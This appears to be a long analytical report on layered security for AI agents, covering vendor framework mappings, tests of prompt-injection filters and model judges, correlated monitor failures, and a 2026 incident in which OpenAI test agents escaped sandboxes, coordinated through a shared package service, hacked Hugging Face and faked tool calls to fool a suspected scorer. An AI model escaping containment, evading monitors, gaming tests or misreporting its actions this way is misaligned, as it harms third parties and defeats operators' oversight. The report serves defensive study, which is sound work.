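| Code execution | Openly harmful scripts | Disguised code; flaws in surrounding software | Infrastructure: sandbox |
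| Memory poisoning | Instructions hidden in stored text | Plausible false facts | Infrastructure and platform: restricted writing, recorded sources |
| Communication between agents | Hostile content in a message | Forged senders; repeated messages | Infrastructure: signatures and message numbers |
| Cascading failure | A step that is clearly wrong by itself | Steps that each look reasonable | Platform: shared limits, circuit breakers, power to pause several agents |
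| Misplaced human trust | Unsupported or manipulative claims | What the reader fails to check | Governance: accurate approval screens; fixed limits behind them |
| Rogue agents | Destructive commands | Hidden purposes; unregistered agents | Infrastructure and platform: limited credentials, register, outside stop switch |

An evaluation-layer check is most useful when the evidence is in the text or action being checked, as in goal hijack and tool misuse. It is much less useful when the decision depends on other facts, such as who holds a token, where a package came from or whether a message has arrived before. A more capable model would not solve this, because those facts are not in its input. The company could supply some of them to the model, but once the software has established that a token belongs to the wrong agent, ordinary code can reject it without a model.

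### A seller's mapping and an independent one

Companies that sell runtime checks have an interest in making their coverage look wide. Lakera's *Security Framework Coverage* is useful because it also sets out what the customer has to do. For each of the ten risks, it shows what Lakera's runtime checks handle, what Lakera's scans of the customer's agent setup handle, and what is left to controls in the customer's own architecture.

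Lakera lists a runtime contribution to nine of the ten risks, all except supply chain. It leaves work to the customer on all ten, including sandboxing against unexpected code, access management against identity abuse, authenticated channels between agents, circuit breakers against cascading failure, and procedures for retiring rogue agents. These are largely the same controls as in the last column of the table above.

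Some of the nine runtime contributions fall outside the evaluation layer. Lakera's only runtime tool against identity abuse is a fixed rule listing allowed and forbidden tools. Lakera screens messages between agents only when the customer routes them through its service, and it describes its coverage of the risk from those messages as indirect. Its scans can flag an unofficial MCP server, but enforcing a ban at the server level was still a planned feature.

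Palo Alto Networks claims that its product covers all ten risks. The product combines several layers, including an inventory of agents and components, permission checks and runtime monitoring. Coverage here means only that some part of the product addresses the risk, so a customer would still need to ask how often it stops the harm. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) presents a guard model for agents and reports that its categories cover six of the ten risks, leaving out supply chain, communication between agents, cascading failure and rogue agents. Lakera claims to help with the last three of those, mostly indirectly, for example by limiting which tools an affected agent can use.

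Gore, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, independently mapped defences to risks for coding agents on a developer's computer and tested part of the mapping. Gore lists sandboxing as a defence against three risks: tool misuse, identity abuse and unexpected code. Lakera mentions it only for unexpected code. Gore assigns content filters to goal hijack and supply chain risks. The mapping leaves out four risks as irrelevant to a single coding agent. It also leaves out misplaced trust, because a lone researcher can't realistically be fooled by a deception they set up themselves.

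Gore ran 23 simple tests on Claude Code and Codex, first without added controls and then with them. A pass scored one point and a partial failure scored half a point.

| Control under test | Claude Code, before and after | Codex, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 67% → 67% | 61% → 61% |
| Skill scanner | 58% → 100% | 17% → 75% |
| Limits on tools | 50% → 100% | 50% → 50% |
| Sandbox | 58% → 100% | 50% → 83% |

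The content filter triggered in only one of the nine tests meant for it. It also flagged the skill scanner as a prompt injection and broke the scanning process, so Gore switched the filter off outside those tests. The models resisted some of the injections without the filter, which left it less room to improve the score.

These results support the mapping only weakly. The tests checked whether each control worked at all, and a sandbox should do well on tests written for sandboxes. Gore looked at several content filters, but the scores in the table come from only one of them, and another might have scored better. The scanner was also slow, taking about two to eight minutes, while the unprotected agent took under 30 seconds. But the clash between the filter and the scanner is a practical problem that no coverage chart would show, because a security tool often handles text about attacks, and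 a filter may treat that text as an attack.

### Filtering injections or making them harmless

People disagree most sharply about which layer should handle prompt injection. Some want to detect hostile text and keep it from the model. Others assume that some of it will get through, and want to build the system so that a hijacked model can do little damage.

David C makes the official case for design. A confused deputy in ordinary software can be fixed, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so the designer has to reduce the consequences. He recommends safeguards that do not rely on a language model. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, while the office-supplies agent reads a supplier's page, it could do only what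 the company would let that supplier do, such as quote a price. It could not place an order or open the company's email.

Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter misses a share m of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If a detector misses 5% of attacks, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting through at least once in 14 attempts, and a 64% chance in 20. Real attackers can learn from each failure, which improves their odds. Repeated attempts don't weaken a spending cap in this way, as long as it also limits the total across many small orders.

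In a large public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), some attacks worked across 21 of 41 target behaviours and on several families of models. The paper concludes that training models to resist attacks is not enough and calls for defences in the system's architecture. It did not test filters, but Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains how an attacker can get past them by hiding an instruction in a puzzle that the main model can solve but the small guard model cannot. A guard as capable as the main model would close that gap but make every request slower and more expensive.

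Designed limits also work when there is no attacker. Of the records that Kumar and colleagues collected, 92 describe failures that no hostile input triggered, and 87 of those caused real harm. A filter for injected instructions would have caught none of them. Tests can hide this weakness because some, such as InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 test cases, consist entirely of attacks.

The best argument for filtering is that strict designs can prevent agents from completing legitimate tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that real tasks often depend on instructions from third parties. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in before it can complete a purchase. The agent may also need to read such a page before it can plan its steps. Only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require this kind of replanning, so the benchmark overstates how well designs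 that fix the plan in advance handle real tasks.

Li and colleagues built 60 longer tasks, each requiring replanning and containing at least one helpful instruction, then combined them with attacks to make 560 test cases. CaMeL had kept most of its usefulness on AgentDojo but lost much of it here because it kept to its original plan. People will switch to a less secure design if a secure one cannot do the job.

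Text filters also did poorly in the same tests. Two of them, ProtectAI and PIGuard, treated so many helpful instructions as attacks that the agents completed almost no tasks. A third, PromptGuard 2, let too many attacks through. Li and colleagues compared these defences on GPT-4o, now an old model, and used fixed attacks, so attackers who adapt might do better. StepGuard, which judges the agent's proposed action instead of screening the text it reads, did much better on AgentDyn and AgentDojo combined, with little loss of completed tasks. The evidence against filtering is therefore stronger for filters that try to recognise hostile text than for checks on the agent's proposed actions.

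Design also cannot remove every harm. In David C's example of the CV with a hidden instruction, the recruiter's system can do damage without a dangerous tool, because its whole job is to score a stranger's text and the attacker wants a false score. Removing its email access would not protect the other candidates. *ResumeShield* (2026), which studies this kind of system, proposes keeping instructions and CVs in separate channels. It still recommends a filter as an extra defence, partly because a flagged passage gives a human reviewer something to examine, but advises operators not to rely on the filter.

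David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, and advises operators to log and respond to failed tool calls as possible early signs of an attack. Operators who relied only on making injections harmless might never learn that someone was probing their system.

In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), most of them at NVIDIA, take a position between the two. They agree that the system's design should provide the main structure, but argue that fixed plans are too brittle for open-ended work, where even a missing piece of software can force a change. However, once an agent can revise its plan and permissions, hostile text can influence the revisions. Some decisions about revisions are too complicated for written rules, so Xiang and colleagues would give those to a model under strict limits. The model would receive a short, structured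 description of the proposed change, without the web page that prompted it, and answer only whether the change looks malicious. Anthropic's reviewer applies part of this idea, since it does not receive tool results.

Xiang and colleagues leave a third group of cases to people. If a user asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, security engineering cannot determine which ones that user considers urgent. A coding agent may read advice to install a package that looks relevant but is malicious, and human programmers fall for the same trick. They argue that even a perfect model could not resolve such ambiguity without human input. Their position paper describes an architecture but does not test it.

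Almost everyone in this dispute would use both methods, but they disagree about which one an operator can rely on. The answer depends on what happens when a filter misses an attack. Suppose a supplier's page contains a hidden instruction for the office-supplies agent. If the instruction is to order 1,200 boxes, a cap blocks it every time. If it is to email the company's price list to a stranger, replacing the agent's email with a fixed form, as suggested earlier, prevents it. In both cases a filter adds useful protection, but little harm results if it misses the instruction.

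If the instruction is to prefer that supplier's paper, neither limit applies, because choosing a supplier is the agent's job. The company then depends on the filter, a second model that compares the choice with the prices, and an occasional audit. That is probably acceptable, since the worst outcome is that the company overpays for some paper. The same gap would be unacceptable in a hospital that let an agent choose between medicines based on manufacturers' web pages. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

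## Tiered control frameworks compared

A company that wants both designed limits and model-based checks has to decide which runs first, what the first passes to the second, and who can overrule the result. Several published frameworks propose arrangements that divide controls into tiers, but the definition of a tier varies between them, and some have not been implemented.

### Fixed rules backed by models

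Google published the simplest framework, *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025), in May 2025. It aims to prevent harmful or unintended actions and the disclosure of private data. Its three principles are that every agent should have identifiable human controllers, that the agent's powers should be limited, and that people should be able to observe its actions and plans.

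Under the first principle, the system must distinguish an authorised user's instructions from all other text, and ask the user before doing anything critical or irreversible. The second principle extends ordinary least privilege: an agent's permissions should also change with its task. An agent helping to write a story, for example, should lose the ability to delete files during that task. The third requires logs of inputs, tool calls and, where possible, reasoning. Each tool also needs a label showing whether it only reads data or can change something.

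Two layers put these principles into practice. The first is a policy engine outside the model. In Google's example, it blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. Its rules can also depend on earlier steps, for instance by holding outgoing email after the agent has read data from a suspicious source. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are hard to write for a large range of actions. Simple rules also cannot reliably distinguish a user's request to summarise and send a document from an attacker's attempt to steal it.

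The second layer uses models to fill that gap. Guard models scan text for signs of attack, and other models predict whether a plan will end badly. Google also includes training the agent's own model to ignore injected instructions, although this happens before release rather than at runtime. If a model rates a plan as risky, it can send the plan to a person or trigger stricter rules in the first layer's policy engine. This is a safe way to connect the layers because a wrong score can add a restriction but cannot remove one.

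Díaz and colleagues report no tests of the arrangement. Google has since published designs that use parts of it, including the refund agent described earlier.

In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, Willison (2025) praised the policy engine and the principle of observable actions but doubted much of the rest. The first principle assumes that a system can reliably separate a user's instructions from untrusted text in the prompt, which Willison considers impossible. Díaz and colleagues concede that current models do not separate the two rigorously. The principle is more realistic as a requirement for the software around the model, which can keep user commands in a separate channel, as CaMeL does.

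Willison also found it hard to imagine how permissions could be adjusted to each task without another model to set them, which an attacker might then influence. Google's Sapien partly addresses this risk, because the model that writes its policies never reads untrusted web pages or files. But an attacker might still influence the permissions if the agent has to revise them after reading a web page.

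The broadest objection is to the whole second layer. Willison had trouble seeing why defences without guarantees are worth adding. Later results suggest they are worth adding, at least against mistakes and overreach. In Anthropic's experiment, for instance, the reviewer model stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. The objection is stronger for defences against attackers, who can keep trying until a model makes a mistake.

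### Detectors without a connection

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is working software that developers can add to agents built on various frameworks. It assigns each agent to one of four privilege levels, called rings, a concept from operating systems, where ring 0 has the most power. An agent's ring depends on its trust score, and a drop in the score can lead to demotion. The toolkit's scoring module uses a moving average of five measures, including policy compliance and output quality. If the rings depend on this average, which changes gradually, an agent with a long good record could keep its privileges for a while after an attacker takes control.

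A tool gateway checks calls to MCP tools in five steps. It rejects forbidden tools, rejects any tool missing from the approved list, searches the arguments for dangerous patterns, counts the call against the agent's budget, and requires human approval for sensitive tools. An error in the gateway blocks the call. The toolkit also has a kill switch, which ends an agent immediately and runs steps to compensate for unfinished work.

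Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (April 2026) assesses version 1.1.0 of the company's own toolkit against the 2023 edition of OWASP's list. The assessors scanned the code twice, independently, and then tried to bypass each protection. They found that the toolkit fully mitigated none of the ten risks and partly covered nine. The tenth, model theft, was out of scope because the toolkit does not host models.

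For six of the ten risks, the toolkit contained detection code that did not lead to enforcement. Most agents connect to the toolkit through an adapter, and the standard adapter code left out several links:

| Component | What it did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection detector | Searched text for known attack patterns | No adapter ran it before an action |
| Rate limiter | Worked out whether an agent had used up its allowance | No adapter consulted it |
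| Token budget tracker | Warned when an agent processed too much text | It never stopped the agent |
| Scope guard | Judged whether a change affected too many files or lines | No other code acted on its verdict |
| Tool scanner | Detected poisoned or altered tool definitions | The gateway did not use its findings |
| Output check | Measured how far an output differed from a baseline | It let every output through |

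One adapter, for Microsoft's own Agent Framework, did stop agents that the toolkit's detector flagged as rogue. Elsewhere, the detector could recommend quarantine but not impose it. Similarly, the kill switch worked only when a person typed a command. As the earlier timing example showed, an agent can take most of its actions while a person decides whether to stop it. Microsoft recommends an optional link that would trigger the switch when an agent's risk score passes a threshold.

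Some components would have been weak even with the missing links in place. The injection detector looked for English phrases, so it would miss a reworded attack or one in German. It also did not scan tool results, so it would miss an instruction hidden on a supplier's page. Another rule blocked actions when the model's confidence fell below 0.8, but it never applied because no supported framework provided a confidence figure. The audit log created a new risk because, by default, it stored the full arguments of every tool call, including any passwords or personal data. Microsoft prioritised fixing this.

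Microsoft says it intentionally separated detection from enforcement so that operators can decide what to enforce. This is reasonable for a toolkit, but a buyer could easily mistake a list of detectors for a list of protections. In its separate comparison with OWASP's list for agents, Microsoft counts a control if it exists, and it expects that a stricter test would find similar gaps. Later versions may have closed some of the gaps found in April. An operator can check by planting a harmless instruction in a tool result and seeing whether the runtime blocks the call that follows.

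### From a risk framework to a platform

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework divides an organisation's work into four functions. Govern sets roles and accountability, Map identifies the context and risks, Measure assesses those risks, and Manage responds to them. NIST leaves the engineering to the organisation. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this engineering on Kubernetes, widely used software for running containers across many machines.

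If the office-supplies agent ran on this platform, it would put its order for paper in a queue. A tool gateway, the only component with a route to the outside world, would check the request against approved lists and rate limits, carry it out and log it. This log and a directory of registered agents serve the Map function by showing which agents exist and what they do to other systems.

For the Measure function, a profiler compares the agent's behaviour with its past behaviour, while a compliance agent checks events against rules. Their findings feed into a severity score. For Manage, a "governing-orchestrator" agent uses a decision tree to choose a response, such as tracking the problem, raising an alert or quarantining the agent. A shadow monitor re-evaluates the actions of high-risk agents, and if it raises a critical alert, the orchestrator cuts all the agent's outbound connections. The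 Govern function includes signed software, authenticated connections between components, and coded rules that a language model translates from laws and company policies.

This design makes the automatic link between detection and containment that Microsoft's toolkit mostly lacked. The response therefore depends heavily on the severity score. Huang and colleagues give two examples, which combine a standard score for software flaws with a score for agent-specific risk:

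| Event | Software flaw score | Agent risk score | Combined score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse by a high-risk agent | 9.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 | Quarantine the agent and revoke its access |
| Supply chain anomaly | 9.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | Track, patch and notify the owner |

Both combined scores equal 0.97 times the average of the two inputs. Averaging lets a low agent score pull a software flaw's near-maximum score down to the middle of the scale. The decision tree also considers how likely and how damaging an attack would be, but in this example a suspect component could keep running while staff prepare a patch. ARC, the risk classification method described earlier, avoids this problem by letting a single high score determine the tier.

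The platform's treatment of ownership is detailed but has a serious gap. Huang and colleagues divide 40 activities among ten roles, and mark who does the work and who is accountable for it. Executives are accountable for setting the kill switch's thresholds, but the tables list nobody as accountable for using the switch during an incident. The orchestrator, one of the ten roles, is accountable for quarantining agents, even though it is software and cannot answer to a customer or a regulator for a mistaken quarantine.

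The shadow monitor may also be less independent than it looks. Huang and colleagues describe it as running in a different container or on a different model, but also describe one local model as the reasoning centre of every agent in the system. If the monitor and the agent share a model, the same hostile text may work against both.

The Map function relies on MAESTRO, a method for finding threats in seven parts of an agent system, from the model to the wider network of agents. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identifies threats that OWASP's version of the method leaves out. For example, an agent can become confused when it works from text written by several other agents with different roles, and agents that are safe individually can cause harm when they coordinate. A company that uses MAESTRO would have to add such threats to its own analysis.

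The evidence for AAGATE is an open-source prototype with screenshots. Huang and colleagues describe a "millisecond kill-switch" but publish no timings for it, and they report no detection or false-alarm rates. They also conclude that every side effect is reversible, which cannot be true because the platform's agents can send email.

### Test plans and stages of autonomy

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a framework from IBM employees, has nine components that cover an agent's design, operation and audit. It starts with a register that links each agent capability to a risk. Each risk then gets a runtime rule and a pre-launch test, and incidents during operation lead to new tests. The containment measures range from slowing the agent down to shutting it down permanently.

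Khan and colleagues want companies to set measurable targets for stopping an agent. A hospital might require the system to halt unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds, at least 99.9% of the time. Their validation plan, for which they have published no results, calls for only 50 to 100 test cases. Even if 100 independent tests all succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. To show that it was below 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 successes in a row.

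*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) organises controls around transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. An agent starts by making recommendations, then shares work with people, then performs limited tasks under review, and finally works more independently within set rules. It should advance only after showing it is reliable, but the paper does not specify how reliable it must be.

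Their "hard" rules block an action or refer it to a person. "Soft" rules produce a warning that a language model can weigh together with the context. In one table, a hard rule blocks the agent from reading secret keys, but the sample code for the same kind of rule lets a person approve the access. In the log of an example email agent, human approval is required once the software has generated an email. Ordinary code could have checked this condition, but a language model does it instead. If the model wrongly decides that the condition hasn't been met, the person never receives the request.

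Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework in live use or compared it with alternatives.

### What counts as a layer

| Framework | Tiers | Enforcement point | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's approach | Fixed rules and model-based defences | Policy engine before each action | The agent's human controllers | Design paper without test results |
| Microsoft's toolkit | Four privilege rings | Tool gateway and policy checks before a call | The operator who sets the policy | Working software; self-assessment with bypass tests |
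| AAGATE | Four NIST functions | Tool gateway; network rules that isolate an agent | Ten roles, including an AI agent | Prototype with screenshots |
| AGENTSAFE | Nine components across design, operation and audit | Policy check before each tool call | People whom the company names for each deployment | Validation plan without results |
| Three-pillar framework | Four stages of autonomy | Rules that block or escalate an action | Approvers named in the policy | Illustrative example |

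All five frameworks place fixed checks between the model's decision and the action, provide for human approval of at least some risky actions, and keep logs. This agreement is only weak evidence that the approach works, because the frameworks share many sources, particularly OWASP and NIST, and most have no test results. They differ more on how to respond to an alarm. AAGATE isolates the agent automatically, AGENTSAFE chooses from a range of responses, and Microsoft's toolkit mostly left the decision to a person. Google's paper concentrates on controlling individual actions.

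Google's two layers work as the word "layer" suggests, because if one fails to stop a harmful purchase, the other still may. Microsoft's rings work differently. An agent belongs to one ring at a time, and if that ring allows too much, the other three give no extra protection. NIST's functions are kinds of work that depend on one another, so a company that fails to map a risk may have nothing to measure or manage. MAESTRO's seven layers are places where something can go wrong.

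The level numbers are also not directly comparable across frameworks. An agent with wide access would have a high tier number in ARC, where Tier 3 carries the most risk, but a low ring number in Microsoft's toolkit, where ring 0 has the most power. MI9's four containment levels instead describe how severely the system restricts an agent after a warning.

These differences matter when a company combines frameworks. Google's two layers, for example, mainly check individual inputs, plans and actions. A company that adopted only those would still need to monitor for harm that builds up over a session and give someone the authority to stop the agent.

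### Scoring documents instead of deployments

The March 2026 study *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* scored OWASP's work on agents highest among 16 frameworks, but it also shows how hard it is to rank such frameworks. The researchers first wrote an 86-chapter description of how multi-agent systems work, then used a generative model to find about 1,700 candidate threats in it. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agent systems reviewed the results, and the researchers organised the threats into 193 items in nine categories.

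Each framework received a score of 1 (minimal guidance), 2 (moderate or indirect coverage) or 3 (a direct and specific remedy) on every item. The coverage figure is the share of items that scored 2 or 3. OWASP's 65.3% represents 126 items, but only 28 of them scored 3. Google's approach reached 44.0%, or 85 items. The study did not include Microsoft's toolkit or AAGATE.

Every item counts equally, so the ranking depends on how the researchers divided the threats. The injection category has seven items, less than 4% of the total, although OWASP puts prompt injection first on its list for language model applications. Non-determinism, which covers unpredictable behaviour by models and planning systems, has 34 items.

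A document can also score well without describing a working control. The US Government Accountability Office's 2021 framework for federal agencies contains no specific technical controls, but its coverage was 40.9%, close to Google's. NIST's risk framework, which does not specify the engineering, scored 48.7%, higher than Google's. These scores reflect which subjects a document addresses, and a broad management document can address many.

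The study's summary also states that no framework covers a majority of the items in any category. That cannot be right if "coverage" has the same meaning throughout, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all items must cover at least 65.3% of the items in at least one category.

Microsoft's assessment shows that a deployment can fall far short of what its documents describe. The toolkit had detectors for nine of the ten risks, but when the assessors traced the code and tried to bypass it, they found that it fully mitigated none of the ten. Ranking deployments would require similar tests of every framework, with comparable results. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), which covers 274 papers, found no universally comparable measure beyond the attack success rate. An agent that refuses every request would score perfectly on that measure, so a fair comparison would also have to include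 completed tasks, false alarms and the time it takes to stop an agent.

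## How layers fail together: two incidents of 2026

All five frameworks stack controls in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. Suppose a company protects an agent with a fixed rule, a reviewer model and a monitor, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all three is

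0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

This is the usual argument for layering, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers without working out the value of each one.

Now suppose that half of each layer's misses have a single shared cause, which defeats all three layers at once. If c is the share of attacks that the shared cause lets through, q is each layer's miss rate on the remaining attacks, and n is the number of layers, the share that gets past every layer is

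P = c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

Here c is 0.05, and q must be about 0.053 for each layer to miss 10% overall. With three layers, P is about 0.0501, so about 5% of attacks succeed, 50 times as many as before. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, because the same 5% would get past it too. Halving c would halve the number of successful attacks.

### Causes that layers share

The most familiar reason layers fail together is a shared model. If a reviewer is built on the agent's own model, text that misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewer. A shared service or data source can have a similar effect. If the office-supplies agent's price cap and its monitor both take prices from the supplier's catalogue, a supplier can get past both by entering a false price. A shared credential can be worse, because whoever obtains it may be able to raise the spending cap and delete the log entry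 of the change.

A shared assumption is harder to notice. If everyone believes an agent cannot reach the internet, nobody limits what it may do there, monitors its outside traffic or decides who should respond to an incident.

Using separate teams and separate code does not guarantee independence either. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) cites Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that programs written by different teams to do the same job can fail together just because some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, a well-disguised attack may get past several detectors that have nothing else in common.

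### Tests of combined checks

Yang measured how often checks on agent actions fail together, using 1,119 written examples, of which a runtime should block 560. One layer consisted of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for patterns. Four language models served as judges. Yang converted each result into the number of independent layers that would have done equally well:

n = ln P / ln g,

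where P is the share of harmful actions that every layer missed and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates.

| Layers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, measured | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and Claude Opus | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 0.2% | 4.6% | 1.5 |

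The rules and the judge made different mistakes, so together they did about as well as two independent layers. The two Claude judges shared about half their misses, as in the example above, and adding a third judge helped little. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped either, and pairs that included a DeepSeek model did only as well as 1.3 to 1.4 independent layers.

Improving one layer did not always improve the stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that three judges together had missed.

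The good result for rules has limits. The rules missed 53% of the harmful cases in a set of cloud and infrastructure actions they did not target, so they added little to the judge. On risky commands collected by another team, the overlap between rules and judges was about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang also did not include an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and then needs to fool only the judge.

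One judge, GPT-5.5, often answered "review", which refers the action to a person. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it does not. The first figure applies only if someone acts on the referral.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards against attackers who did adapt. They express the joint miss rate of two layers in terms of the correlation ρ between their failures:

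P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each layer misses 10%, the two together miss 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. This formula applies when both layers receive the same input. If an attacker designs a separate prompt for each safeguard, the results show which harmful requests can get past both, but not whether a single prompt can get past both.

Two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from that. Much of the overlap came from how readily the model answered each request in the first place. In every comparison precise enough to tell, the combined layers let through more attacks than the single-layer results predicted. They also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

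One of the seven safeguards, a guard model, provided most of the protection, cutting the success rate of the first kind of attack from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack, using a thirtieth of the search effort, succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time. The targets were old chat models, Vicuna and Llama 2, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents, but they show that a stack of defences can depend mostly on one layer.

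Layers can also interfere with each other. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences against prompt injection, alone and in combination, on AgentDojo tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Defences | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| Markers around untrusted text; a filter on available tools | 0.4% | 77.5% |
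| A check on tool calls; removal of command-like text | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| The previous two, plus two more text defences | 0.0% | 5.0% |

The four-defence stack stopped every attack in the test, but two of its defences were enough to do that, and the other two mainly kept the agent from doing its work. Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of the 38 failures on harmless tasks to interactions between defences. For example, one defence could remove text that the next one needed to recognise a legitimate tool call. Repairing these conflicts raised the completion rate from 5% to 35%, still less than half that of the simpler stack.

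When attackers tailored their text to the whole stack, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the four-defence stack, the same rate as against the stack with only markers and a tool filter, so the two extra layers added no protection against these attacks.

### OpenAI's shared package service

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis the same day.

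The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full capability, OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking, so containment depended on infrastructure.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal package service, Artifactory, that could fetch them from outside. Many sandboxes used this service with the same credential. The agents' isolation from the internet and from each other therefore depended on this one service.

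Both barriers began to fail in May. An agent that lacked a file left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found the notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The agents needed no security flaw to do this, because the shared credential let them write files. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. On 26 June, they used another flaw to gain administrator access with the shared credential.

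### The warnings and the restart

Detection worked at first. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an agent probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's account gives no reason for this decision.

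The agents kept their administrator access for another week. Late on 4 July, their heavy use of the package service crashed it, and the next day responders discovered how far the agents had taken it over. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then built a new copy of the service, removed the shared credential from new research workloads and blocked the routes the agents had exploited.

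When testing resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response had still not learned why the message board mattered. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, and the responders of 27 June had also found the board. But no one had treated coordination between agents as a danger in its own right.

The repairs closed known holes, but the sandboxes still relied on a shared service with a connection to the outside, which had made those holes dangerous. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but by the first minutes of 8 July agents had found another way through. Later that day, they set up a new message board using a different feature of the service.

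On 9 July, one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, as intended. The agent then went through the package service.

### The intrusion and the response

The agents suspected that Hugging Face held material about their test. On 10 July, one found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed, and shared them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

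Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, when agents were attacking its internal systems.

Responders began to stop the runs about five and a half hours after that alert. In the meantime, agents took control of a host machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder who got past the prevention layer could therefore also get credentials for part of the detection layer.

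On 20 July, OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in. It blocked the test from running, cut outbound access and removed the package service from the research environment. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model responsible for most of the activity.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

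About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the same research model. The copies often understood one another's cryptic notes, perhaps because they were so similar. Once the attack began, more than 90% of the agents that had been active on the board quickly joined it. A company that treats 1,000 copies of a model as 1,000 independent risks will underestimate the chance that they all misbehave together.

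The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed a scorer would read their records and reject improperly obtained answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. According to METR, OpenAI did not run such a check.

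This belief also led agents to tamper with the records. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples were small tests, and setting up the deception left visible traces. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately used. The two accounts may refer to different records, but METR's finding is a reason to compare an agent's transcript with a log recorded outside the agent's machine.

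The transcripts were so long that the researchers investigating the attack relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing, and could have deliberately misled the researchers, though they found no case of this.

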